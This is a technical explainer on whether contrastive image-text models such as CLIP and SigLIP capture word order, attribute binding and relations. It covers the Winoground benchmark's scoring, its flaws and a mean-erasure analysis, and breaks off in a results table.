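# Whether contrastive image-text embeddings capture word order, attribute binding and relations between objects

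## How a dual encoder scores an image against a caption

A contrastive image-text model is a neural network that turns an image and a caption each into a vector (a list of numbers), then compares the vectors to rate how well the two match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Such models are good at recognising that a picture contains a dog and a cat, but much worse at telling which of two captions fits when both use the same words. On Winoground, a test made up of such captions (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), CLIP picked the right caption for both images of a pair in 30.75% of cases, against 25% for random guessing. Researchers disagree about why these models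 struggle here. The vectors may lack information about how the words and objects fit together, or they may hold it in a form that the match score misses.

### Two encoders and one number

CLIP is a dual encoder, with separate networks for images and text that interact only when the model compares their outputs.

The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP uses a Vision Transformer as its image encoder. The encoder cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. The results pass through twelve transformer layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted average of the others, so the vector for a patch of fur can come to reflect the ear next to it. The 49 vectors that come out are the patch embeddings. An additional vector, the class token,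 passes through the same layers and collects information about the whole picture (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). CLIP uses the class token's final value as the summary of the image. Other models summarize the image differently. SigLIP 2, for example, uses a small attention layer that learns how much weight to give each patch (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025).

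The text encoder is also a transformer. It lowercases the caption, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 49,152) and adds a marker at each end. A causal mask prevents each token from drawing on later ones, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes. In "a photo of a dog", the vector for "photo" therefore contains nothing about the dog. Because the closing marker comes last, it can draw on the whole caption, and CLIP uses the vector at that position as the caption's summary.

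A learned matrix then maps each summary into a shared space, which has 512 dimensions in ViT-B/32. The two results are the pooled embeddings, one vector for the whole image and one for the whole caption. The patch and token embeddings play no further part in the score. If $f(I)$ is the pooled embedding of image $I$ and $g(T)$ that of caption $T$, the model scales both to length one and takes their inner product:

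$$x = \frac{f(I)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert}, \qquad y = \frac{g(T)}{\lVert g(T)\rVert}, \qquad s(I,T) = x \cdot y$$

The score is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the image and caption vectors. It can in principle range from −1 to 1, but in *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never observed a negative value for CLIP and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4. A score of 0.3 means little on its own, and the result of a test depends on which of two scores is higher.

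The text encoder processes the caption without access to the image, so it cannot check whether the black patches belong to the dog. A joint scorer, which processes the image and caption together, can use both to make that check.

### The contrastive objective

Training runs on batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. The model computes the cosine similarity of all $N \times N$ combinations, and the loss pushes the scores of the $N$ true pairs up and the scores of the rest down. With $x_i$ for the normalised embedding of image $i$, $y_j$ for that of caption $j$ and $\tau$ for a number called the temperature, the loss is:

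$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the true caption for image $i$, out of the $N$ captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the true image for caption $i$, out of the $N$ images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared 32,768 true pairs with about 1.07 billion wrong ones.

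The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in cosine counts. CLIP learns it during training, starting from 0.07, and caps $1/\tau$ at 100. At the cap, a caption whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability. The model can therefore assign a high probability to one caption even when all the cosines lie in a narrow range.

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaced the choice among $N$ candidates with a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each caption in the batch belongs to each image. The loss for its model, SigLIP, therefore needs no normalizing sum over the batch, and a learned bias term offsets the large majority of "no" answers. SigLIP still scores a match by the cosine similarity of two pooled embeddings, so it can lose the same information that CLIP loses by comparing two single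 vectors.

OpenAI chose the contrastive objective for efficiency. The team first trained a model to write out each image's caption. It learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained, ignoring their order. Switching the simpler model to the contrastive objective made learning another four times as efficient. Text without word order was therefore good enough for recognising objects, the measure that guided the design. The June 2026 textbook notes that simple bag-of-words features can still serve as the text side of a CLIP model.

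### What people use the scores for

Search is the use that depends most on keeping the encoders separate. The owner of an image collection can embed every picture once and store the vectors. A new query then needs only one pass through the text encoder and one inner product per image. A joint scorer must run every image through the network again for each query, which *Vision-Free Retrieval* (Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues, 2025) describes as impractical. *NeoMME* (2026), a paper on a single-network alternative, describes the drawback of separate encoders as limited interaction between the modalities.

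The same score can sort images into classes for which the user has no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the model picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the image. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

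Researchers also use the score to grade machine-generated captions. The CLIPScore of a caption is $2.5 \times \max(\cos, 0)$, where the factor of 2.5 stretches the usual range of values to roughly 0 to 1. Hessel and colleagues tested it on captions with one noun phrase replaced by a plausible wrong one, such as "motorcycle" by "bicycle". CLIP gave the true caption the higher score in 87.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a good result, but it only tests a change of words. A score that ignored how words are arranged would not penalise a caption for attaching every colour to the wrong object.

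The image encoder can also supply the visual input to larger models that answer questions about pictures in text. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 210 such models from 70 image encoders and three small language models. The top-ranked encoders came from SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP, two families trained on image-text pairs. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the language model, the best SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 54.97 over eleven benchmarks, compared with 45.95 for the best encoder trained without language supervision. These multimodal models usually use the patch embeddings instead of the pooled one, so a weakness in the pooled score may not affect them.

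For the other uses, the weakness matters whenever a description mentions more than one thing. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) cites the example of a picture of a man in a red shirt next to a gray horse, for which CLIP models have scored the caption "a man in a gray shirt next to a red horse" higher than the correct one.

### Word order, attribute binding and relations

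Compositional structure is the part of a caption's meaning that depends on how its words fit together, not just on which words it contains. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) splits this structure into parts and introduces a separate test for each.

A word-order test checks whether a model is sensitive to the order of words at all. It might compare "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" with "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". Attribute binding means matching each property to the right object, which separates "the black jacket and the blue sky" from "the blue jacket and the black sky". A relation is a link between objects in which the roles matter, so "the dog is behind the tree" describes a different picture from "the tree is behind the dog".

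Capturing word order, attribute binding and relations are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the others. FLAVA, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested alongside CLIP, chose the right caption in 73% of attribute cases but only 25% of relation cases. Guessing would give 50% in both. In a word-order test, a model may prefer the well-formed caption because the other is not grammatical English, without using the image. Captions with different word orders can also describe the same scene, as "the cat is being chased by a dog" and "the dog is chasing a cat" do.

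The common name for failure on all of these is bag-of-words behaviour. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, define it as a general tendency to treat an image or a text as an unordered set of concepts. The simplest text encoder that behaves this way adds up one fixed vector per word. Take four dimensions, for dog, cat, black and white, and give "a" and "and" the zero vector. Then "a black dog and a white cat" becomes

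$$(0,0,1,0) + (1,0,0,0) + (0,0,0,1) + (0,1,0,0) = (1,1,1,1)$$

and "a white dog and a black cat" is the same sum with its terms in another order, so it is also $(1,1,1,1)$. Scaled to length one, both are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. An image with embedding $(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)$ scores $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$ with either caption. The tie holds for every possible image, and a perfect image encoder could not break it.

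The word-sum model is still useful because it goes wrong only when two candidate captions contain the same words. "A black dog and a black cat" becomes $(1,1,2,0)$, which points in a different direction from the vector for the caption that mentions both colours. An image whose embedding is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ scores about 0.82 with the first caption and 1 with the second.

CLIP's text encoder can take word order into account. It adds position information to every token, and attention can write "black" into the vector for "dog" when "dog" follows "black". Experiments confirm that real encoders respond to order. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that swapping the first two sentences of long image descriptions lowered the rate at which CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 matched images to them, with the largest drop, 8.5%, for SigLIP 2. The swap barely changes the meaning, though,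 so the drop shows sensitivity to word position and is little evidence of understanding. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), shuffling the words of a search query changed which images came up, but less than cutting the query down to its nouns or keywords did.

### Where the failure could arise

Suppose $y$ is the normalised embedding of the true caption and $y'$ that of the swapped caption. An image with embedding $x$ prefers the true caption exactly when

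$$x \cdot (y - y') > 0$$

The difference $y - y'$ is zero in the word-sum model but generally nonzero in a transformer, where the inequality can fail for several reasons.

The text encoder may cause the failure if it makes $y - y'$ so small or so erratic that the difference carries no usable information about which animal is black. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) attributes the problem to the text encoder. The image encoder may also cause the failure if it gives almost the same $x$ to a photograph of a black dog with a white cat and to one of a white dog with a black cat. The same caption would then score higher for both photographs, and it would be wrong for one of them.

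The comparison can also fail when both encoders capture which attribute belongs to which object. The image vector may record this binding along one direction and the caption vector along another, so the inner product doesn't match them. Koishigarina and colleagues defend this account and point out that a fault in the encoders would require retraining, while a fault in the matching might need only a light adjustment to the existing vectors. A more pessimistic view is that one vector for the image and one for the caption are not enough. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) offers a proof that, under strong assumptions, summed embeddings are identical when attributes are swapped.

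The training objective and data are a different kind of cause, because they act through the encoders' weights. The contrastive loss penalises a model only for confusing captions in the same batch, and Peleg and colleagues observe that batches rarely contain a caption so similar to the true one that a bag of words couldn't tell them apart. The content of the web captions also matters. If a list of the objects in a picture is enough to pick out its caption from the 32,768 in a batch, the loss does little to teach a model which animal is black.

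## Winoground: two images, two captions, the same words

A dual encoder rejects a swapped caption when $x \cdot (y - y') > 0$, so one way to test it is to collect photographs whose captions use the same words and count how often the inequality holds. Winoground does this with 400 items, each made of two images, $I_0$ and $I_1$, and two captions, $T_0$ and $T_1$. One item pairs "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" with "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores each image with each caption, one pair at a time, without training on the items. The name comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a language test in which the same pronoun refers to different things in two almost identical sentences.

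### Four annotators and 400 items

Thrush and colleagues had four expert annotators, with experience in vision-and-language research and computational linguistics, write the captions and search the stock-photo agency Getty Images for pictures to go with them. An item qualified if its annotator preferred the pairings $(I_0,T_0)$ and $(I_1,T_1)$ to the crossed ones, and if the captions contained the same words or morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) in a different order. Including morphemes allowed pairs such as "watching the present" and "presenting the watch". The instructions encouraged creativity, so the collection mixes plain scenes with wordplay. It has 800 images and 800 captions, which make 1,600 pairings within items, half of them correct.

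Each item has a tag for the kind of swap. Object swaps (141 items) exchange noun phrases, as in the lightbulb example. Relation swaps (233 items) move verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs, as in "the taller person hugs the shorter person". The remaining 26 items, tagged "both", combine the two or change a word's part of speech, as when "fire truck" becomes "truck fire".

These labels do not match the distinction between attribute binding and relations. "Painting the white wall red" and "painting the red wall white" differ by a swap of colours, which is a matter of binding, but Winoground labels the pair as relation. The captions in the lightbulb item differ in which thing surrounds the other, which is a relation, but Winoground labels the pair as object.

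The three broad tags are divided into 70 finer ones, some with a single item. The annotators also recorded whether a caption has one main predicate or two, and 108 items have two, as in "left is blue and right is red". Some items also have tags for their images. Of these, 41 require the model to understand a symbolic picture such as a child's drawing, 31 use two photographs from the same series, and 24 depend on an idiom or on which of two readings of a sentence is more natural.

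### Three scores and what guessing earns

Write $s_{ij}$ for the model's score for image $I_i$ with caption $T_j$, so that $s_{00}$ and $s_{11}$ belong to the true pairs. An item passes each test under these conditions:

$$\text{Text:}\quad s_{00} > s_{01} \ \text{ and } \ s_{11} > s_{10}$$

$$\text{Image:}\quad s_{00} > s_{10} \ \text{ and } \ s_{11} > s_{01}$$

$$\text{Group:}\quad \min(s_{00}, s_{11}) > \max(s_{01}, s_{10})$$

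For Text Score, the model must score each image higher with its own caption than with the other caption. For Image Score, it must score each caption higher with its own image than with the other image. The Group condition requires both, so both true pairs must outscore both crossed pairs. Thrush and colleagues added it because earlier work on the Winograd challenge had found that scoring twin sentences separately overstates what a model can do.

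A model passes an item no matter how small its margin. Of all the models that Thrush and colleagues tested, only the large version of ViLLA, a joint scorer, passed the lightbulb item, and it did so by 0.00013.

A model that assigned scores at random would win each comparison half the time. Passing Text Score requires winning two comparisons that share no scores, so the chance is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 25\%$, and the same holds for Image Score. For Group Score, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Winoground* gives the chance as 16.67%. Four scores can fall in $4! = 24$ orders, all equally likely under random scoring, and an item passes only if both true pairs score higher than both crossed pairs, which happens in $2 \times 2 = 4$ of those orders. Multiplying the Text and Image chances would give only 6.25%, which is wrong because the two conditions use the same four scores and so are not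 independent. A random scorer that passes the Text condition also passes the Image condition two times in three.

*Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) still gives the wrong figure for chance on Group Score, about 0.063. A Group Score of 8% is about half of what guessing would produce, but against the 0.063 baseline it looks like a small success.

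A model can also score below chance. The word-sum model gives both captions of an item the same vector, so $s_{00} = s_{01}$ and $s_{11} = s_{10}$. Every Text comparison is then a tie, which counts as a failure. The Image condition also fails, because it would require each image to outscore the other. A pure bag-of-words model therefore gets 0% on all three scores, and a model that scores near 25% on Text Score is at least responding to word order, even if its responses have little to do with the picture.

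### The results of 2022

Thrush and colleagues compared the models with crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one image and one caption and answered whether they matched. At least ten workers judged each of the 1,600 pairings, and the human score $s_{ij}$ is the share who answered yes.

The models were ten transformers and two older recurrent networks, several in more than one version. Most of the transformers were joint scorers. The table shows scores for some of the models, in per cent.

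| Scorer | Type | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | people | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random guessing | | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | dual encoder | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| FLAVA, contrastive | dual encoder | 25.25 | 13.50 | 9.00 |
| FLAVA, matching head | joint scorer | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| UNITER-large | joint scorer | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| ViLLA-large | joint scorer | 37.00 | 13.25 | 11.00 |
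| VinVL | joint scorer | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| LXMERT | joint scorer | 19.25 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| VisualBERT | joint scorer | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

No model reached chance on Image Score or Group Score, and the best Text Score was less than half the human score. The 2022 Winoground results therefore gave little reason to blame the dual-encoder design in particular, although later models that process image and caption together have done much better. FLAVA allows the closest comparison because it can score a pair either way. Its matching head, a classifier that works on image and caption features after they have interacted, beat its contrastive score by 7 points on Text, 7 on Image and about 5 on Group. It was still below chance on Image and Group.

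CLIP's Text Score was 7 points lower than UNITER's, even though CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs and UNITER on about 4.2 million images and 9.6 million captions. Data did seem to matter among the models with smaller training sets. Leaving out CLIP and FLAVA, Thrush and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the number of training images and Text Score. These models also differ in architecture, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of data.

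### Where CLIP's passes come from

CLIP's results vary widely with the kind of swap:

| Tag | Items | CLIP Text | CLIP Image | CLIP Group | Crowd Text | Crowd Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object swap | 141 | 34.75 | 7.80 | 6.38 | 92.20 | 88.65 |
| Relation swap | 233 | 22.75 | 8.58 | 5.58 | 89.27 | 86.70 |
| Both | 26 | 80.77 | 42.31 | 38.46 | 76.92 | 57.69 |
| Two main predicates | 108 | 18.52 | 3.70 | 1.85 | 95.37 | 93.52 |

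CLIP's Text Score is higher than the crowd workers' on the "both" items. Thrush and colleagues point out that these items have some of the shortest and least compositional captions in the dataset. A model can tell a fire truck from a truck fire by recognising which one is in the photograph, without working out who does what to whom.

These 26 "both" items raise CLIP's overall scores. Converted to counts, those scores are 123 Text passes out of 400 items, 21 of them on "both" items, and 32 Group passes, 10 of them on "both" items. On the other 374 items, CLIP's Text Score was 27.3%, close to guessing, and its Group Score was 5.9%.

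Caption length correlated positively with Group Score for people (0.20) and negatively for CLIP (−0.22). People also did better on items with two main predicates than on items with one, while CLIP's Text Score fell from 35.27% with one predicate to 18.52% with two. Longer captions give people more detail to check against the picture, but they seem to add little usable information for CLIP about how the words fit together. The longer captions may also describe busier scenes.

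Pairs of photographs from the same series were even harder. On these, CLIP had a Text Score of 8.70% and an Image Score of zero, while the crowd scored above 90% on both. Thrush and colleagues list 31 such items, but the percentages are all multiples of 1/23, so they appear to be based on 23 items, which would mean CLIP passed the text test on two.

### Items that test something else

Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, asked how many of the 400 items really test composition. One researcher reviewed every item, took notes and reduced them to six tags. The others checked the tagging and settled disagreements by discussion. An item can have several tags, and 171 items have none.

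Winoground's Text Score measures whether a model picks the right caption for each image, and its Image Score measures whether the model picks the right image for each caption. Diwan and colleagues reverse these definitions in their background section but follow the original ones in their appendix and results. They report overall CLIP scores of 27.50 for Text, 12.00 for Image and 9.50 for Group, listed beside the human scores in the original order, so the labels don't need to be swapped. The next table gives CLIP's scores by tag.

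| Tag | What it marks | Items | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | the swapped words change meaning, as in compounds and idioms | 30 | 76.67 | 36.67 | 33.33 |
| Ambiguously correct | a caption fits both images, or neither quite | 46 | 30.43 | 15.22 | 13.04 |
| Visually difficult | a key detail is small, blurred or hidden | 38 | 15.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unusual image | a scene unlikely to appear in training data | 56 | 25.00 | 8.93 | 5.36 |
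| Unusual text | awkward or ungrammatical wording | 50 | 30.00 | 16.00 | 10.00 |
| Complex reasoning | counting, world knowledge or inference | 78 | 24.36 | 7.69 | 3.85 |
| No tag | ordinary items | 171 | 30.41 | 11.11 | 8.19 |

Some Winoground items are hard for reasons unrelated to word order. One visually difficult item depends on the colour of a woman's eyes, which a model may not be able to see at low input resolution. Another, in the complex reasoning category, requires reading the French words for hot and cold in the image. Failing either item is poor evidence that a model treats captions as bags of words.

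The untagged items, such as the mug in some grass and the grass in a mug, are the strongest evidence because they do not have these flaws. CLIP's scores on them are close to its scores on the full set, with a Group Score of 8.19% against 9.50%, so flawed items cannot explain why it does badly.

The non-compositional items raise CLIP's score, as the "both" items do. They account for 23 of its 110 Text passes in this run, and without them its Text Score would be 23.5%, slightly below chance. Diwan and colleagues take the contrast between these items and the rest as a sign that Winoground is hard for CLIP because of composition. The contrast supports that reading, but a pair such as "banana split" and its reversal usually comes with photographs of visibly different things, so the images may be easier to tell apart as well as the captions.

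### Finding the right picture among 800

The low scores might also mean that CLIP fails to recognise what is in these photographs. To check, Diwan and colleagues scored all 800 images against all 800 captions and measured recall at 10, the share of cases in which the correct match was among the model's top ten candidates. CLIP ranked the right image in its top ten for 81.3% of captions, and the right caption in its top ten for 78.4% of images. Guessing would succeed 1.25% of the time. So CLIP usually recognises the content of a Winoground picture well enough to rank the right caption in the top ten of 800.

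Given a caption, CLIP ranked the right image first in 32.9% of cases ($k=1$) and in the top two in 54.4% ($k=2$). A model can succeed at $k=2$ by returning both images of an item without telling them apart, but success at $k=1$ requires distinguishing them. If CLIP found the right item and then ordered its two images at random, recall at $k=1$ would be about half of recall at $k=2$. It was about 60%. This comparison is rough because images from other items can also take second place.

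UNITER and LXMERT, the two joint scorers in the same recall test, did worse than CLIP. UNITER found the right match in its top ten about 55% of the time in both directions, while LXMERT did so 26.5% of the time from caption to image and 15.6% from image to caption. UNITER's Winoground scores were close to CLIP's, but the recall test shows that it was much less able to recognise what the items are about, so two models can get similar Winoground scores for different reasons.

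Diwan and colleagues also tested whether models fail because they have not been trained on the task or cannot compare the candidates directly. They trained a small four-layer network on 300 items to choose between two candidates, using the pooled outputs of UNITER or LXMERT, and tested it on the other 100. Across eleven runs per setting, accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 59.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a control with half of the items' labels flipped, it ranged from 42.2% to 58.5%. The network learned little or nothing that carried over to new items. However, 300 items are few for training such a network, and the researchers accept that another kind of probe might succeed. They did not run this test on CLIP. From these results and their experiments on reworded captions, they conclude that the main difficulty is combining visual and textual information.

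### Why people can disagree with the labels

The crowd workers' Group Score of 85.5% means that they failed 58 of the 400 items. Some of these failures come from differences in the task. The expert annotators saw both images and both captions and chose the better match, so the labels record a preference. The crowd workers saw one image with one caption and answered yes or no to whether they matched.

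The two procedures give different answers when a caption is true of both pictures. One item contrasts "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" with "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass". In one photograph the child looks through the glass, and in the other the child holds it at their side. All ten workers accepted the first caption for both photographs, which is literally correct, so the two human scores tied, and a tie counts as a failure. On the items tagged for such shades of meaning, the crowd's Group Score was 41.18%. Thrush and colleagues expect that people would do much better if they saw all four parts of an item together, or if many more people voted.

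The 46 ambiguously correct items have the same problem. In one of them, the caption "the person with the kids is sitting" is true of both images. Diwan and colleagues note that even a perfect judge could score zero on some of these items when shown one pair at a time.

When both captions are true, a model has some advantage over a crowd worker, because its cosine similarity is graded and can be higher for the caption that fits better. But contrastive training treats only one caption in the batch as correct, so it does not train the model to rank two valid ones. Ambiguity does not explain CLIP's result, since its Group Score on the ambiguous items was 13.04%, higher than on the full set.

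### What 400 items can establish

With $n$ items and a pass rate $p$, sampling error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For Text Score at chance, with $n = 400$, that is 2.2 percentage points, so a random scorer would get between about 21% and 29% in 95% of attempts. For Group Score, the range is about 13% to 20%. CLIP's Group Score of 8.00% is too far below both chance and the crowd workers' 85.5% for sampling error to explain either gap. VinVL's 14.50%, the best Group Score in 2022, is consistent with guessing.

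Smaller differences between models are hard to interpret. Thrush and colleagues split the data into four groups of 100 and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the four results. The intervals for Text Score were 25.03 to 36.47 for CLIP and 33.32 to 42.68 for UNITER-large. These overlap, so the experiment does not firmly rank the two models.

The evaluation code also adds noise. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, reran the same CLIP ViT-B/32 and got 31.00 for Text, 11.25 for Image and 9.00 for Group. Across this run and the two from 2022, the model's Text Score ranges from 27.50 to 31.00, a difference of 3.5 points, or 14 items. If a new method beats a published CLIP baseline by three points, the gain may come from a difference in set-up, unless its developers ran the baseline themselves.

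Scores on subsets of Winoground are even weaker evidence. On the 171 untagged items, a random scorer's Text Score would fall between about 18% and 32%, so CLIP's 30.41% does not clearly beat guessing. Most of the 70 fine-grained tags cover too few items to support conclusions about particular constructions. Winoground can show that a model fails badly, but it is too small to identify which kinds of sentence cause the failure. The captions are also all in English, which relies heavily on word order, so the results may not carry over to languages that mark grammatical roles in other ways.

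### Dual encoders since 2022

Anudeep and Poddar tested five dual encoders:

| Model | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 31.00 | 11.25 | 9.00 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 28.25 | 10.50 | 7.25 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION) | 35.00 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| SigLIP-base | 33.00 | 13.00 | 10.25 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 37.25 | 16.50 | 12.25 |

OpenAI's larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, did no better than the smaller ViT-B/32. The LAION model has the same architecture as ViT-B/32 but was trained on a public collection of web images. It scored 4 points higher on Text and no higher on Group. SigLIP-SO400M, the best of the five models, passed the Group condition on 49 items, fewer than the roughly 67 expected from random scoring. Its Text Score was clearly above chance but no higher than UNITER-large's in 2022.

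Some later papers base their main results on the 171 untagged items, and those figures are not directly comparable with scores on all 400. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2025) does this and puts the full-set results in an appendix. It also introduces a similar test, BISCOR-NAT, built by searching a larger dataset for pairs of captions with exactly the same words. The search found nearly 6,000 candidates, from which three annotators kept 427. On these items, the giant version of SigLIP 2 usually chose the right caption for an image (a Text Score of 75.4%), but it matched both captions to their own images in only 9.1% of items (its Image Score). Its Group Score was 8.2%.

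## What a failed Winoground item shows

SigLIP 2 was far better at choosing captions than at choosing images on BISCOR-NAT. In November 2026, Anudeep and Poddar traced the same gap on Winoground to a part of the score that has little to do with word order in the caption.

### Margins and offsets

As before, $s_{ij}$ is the model's score for image $I_i$ with caption $T_j$. Each image has two scores, and Anudeep and Poddar split them into an average and a contrast:

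$$a_i = \frac{s_{i0}+s_{i1}}{2}, \qquad b_i = \frac{s_{i0}-s_{i1}}{2}$$

The average $a_i$ measures how well the image fits what the two captions have in common. The contrast $b_i$ is positive if the image scores higher with $T_0$ and negative if it scores higher with $T_1$. An item therefore passes Text Score when $b_0 > 0 > b_1$, and the averages play no role. They do matter for Image Score, which compares two images under one caption:

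$$s_{00}-s_{10} = (b_0-b_1) + (a_0-a_1)$$

$$s_{11}-s_{01} = (b_0-b_1) - (a_0-a_1)$$

An item passes Image Score only if both differences are positive. Anudeep and Poddar call $m = b_0-b_1$ the joint-matching margin and $o = |a_0-a_1|$ the cross-image offset. The item passes exactly when $m > o$.

Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | $T_0$ | $T_1$ | Average $a_i$ | Contrast $b_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
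| $I_0$ | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.290 | 0.010 |
| $I_1$ | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.335 | −0.005 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption, so the item passes Text Score. But $I_1$ scores higher than $I_0$ with both captions, so $T_0$ is matched to the wrong image and the item fails Image Score. The margin (0.015) is smaller than the offset (0.045). Overall, the model still scores the correct pairing higher, with a total of 0.64 against 0.61 for the swapped pairing.

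Captions can have an offset too, when one of them scores higher than the other with both images. Its size is $q = |b_0+b_1|$, the gap between the two captions' average scores, and the Text condition is equivalent to $m > q$. In the example $q$ is 0.005, which the margin exceeds. Every criterion therefore compares the same margin with a different threshold:

| Criterion | Condition | Random scoring | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
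|---|---|---|---|
| Text Score | $m > q$ | 25% | 31.00% |
| Image Score | $m > o$ | 25% | 11.25% |
| Group Score | $m > o$ and $m > q$ | 16.67% | 9.00% |
| Joint matching | $m > 0$ | 50% | 64.50% |

Joint matching tests only whether the correct assignment of captions to images has the higher total score. Random scoring passes half the time because there are only two assignments.

CLIP passed the Text condition on 124 of the 400 items, and 36 of those (29%) also passed the Image condition. For a random scorer, two thirds of the items that passed Text would also pass Image. Of CLIP's 355 Image failures, 213 (60%) had a positive margin no larger than the offset. In the other 142, the swapped assignment scored at least as high as the correct one. Across the five dual encoders that Anudeep and Poddar tested, offsets accounted for 60% to 64% of the Image failures.

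The geometry of similar captions helps to explain why offsets are so often the larger quantity. Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be the normalised image embeddings and $y_0$ and $y_1$ the normalised caption embeddings. With $\bar y = \tfrac12(y_0+y_1)$ and $\delta = \tfrac12(y_0-y_1)$,

$$o = |(x_0-x_1)\cdot\bar y|, \qquad m = (x_0-x_1)\cdot\delta$$

The offset and the margin both depend on the same difference between images, but $\bar y$ is much longer than $\delta$ when the caption embeddings are similar. If their cosine similarity is 0.95, $\bar y$ has length 0.99 and $\delta$ has length 0.16. An image difference at the same angle to both vectors then adds about six times as much to the offset as to the margin.

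### Removing what the captions share

Anudeep and Poddar remove the offset with an operation they call mean-erasure. It takes the average of the two caption embeddings, subtracts from each image embedding its component in that direction, and rescales the result to length one:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot\hat y)\,\hat y, \qquad \hat y = \frac{\bar y}{\lVert\bar y\rVert}$$

The encoders stay as they are, and the operation does not use the correct answers.

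A short proof shows that mean-erasure leaves every caption ranking unchanged. Both captions have length one, so

$$\bar y\cdot\delta = \tfrac14\left(\lVert y_0\rVert^2-\lVert y_1\rVert^2\right) = 0$$

Removing the $\bar y$ component therefore does not change the contrast $b_i = x\cdot\delta$. After the projection, image $i$ scores $b_i/r_i$ with $T_0$ and $-b_i/r_i$ with $T_1$, where $r_i$ is the length of the projected vector. Because $r_i$ is positive, the image still scores higher with the same caption as before, so Text Score does not change.

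If an item passes Text Score, then $b_0 > 0 > b_1$, so $b_0/r_0 > b_1/r_1$. Both Image comparisons now require only this second inequality, so every item that passes Text also passes Group. Since no item can pass Group without passing Text, the new Group Score equals the old Text Score.

In the example above, the four scores before rescaling become 0.010 and −0.010 for $I_0$, and −0.005 and 0.005 for $I_1$. Each caption now scores higher with its own image than with the other one.

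The equality holds only for items with two images and two captions. Anudeep and Poddar give a three-by-three example in which every image scores highest with its own caption, yet a caption still scores highest with the wrong image after they subtract each image's average score.

### Results on Winoground and ColorSwap

Anudeep and Poddar applied mean-erasure to Winoground and to ColorSwap, a test by Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues (2024) that swaps only colour words. One ColorSwap caption describes "someone holding a yellow umbrella wearing a white dress". Each of the 1,000 examples, 300 of which are for testing, has two captions and two images. Annotators wrote some captions and produced others with templates or language models. The images were made with image generators, which often mixed up the colours, so annotators kept only the images that matched their captions.

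Each cell for a Group Score gives the figure before and after mean-erasure, in per cent:

| Model | Winoground Group | Winoground joint matching | ColorSwap Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 9.00 → 31.00 | 64.50 | 12.0 → 35.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 7.25 → 28.25 | 65.50 | 7.3 → 32.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION) | 8.25 → 35.00 | 66.25 | 23.3 → 56.3 |
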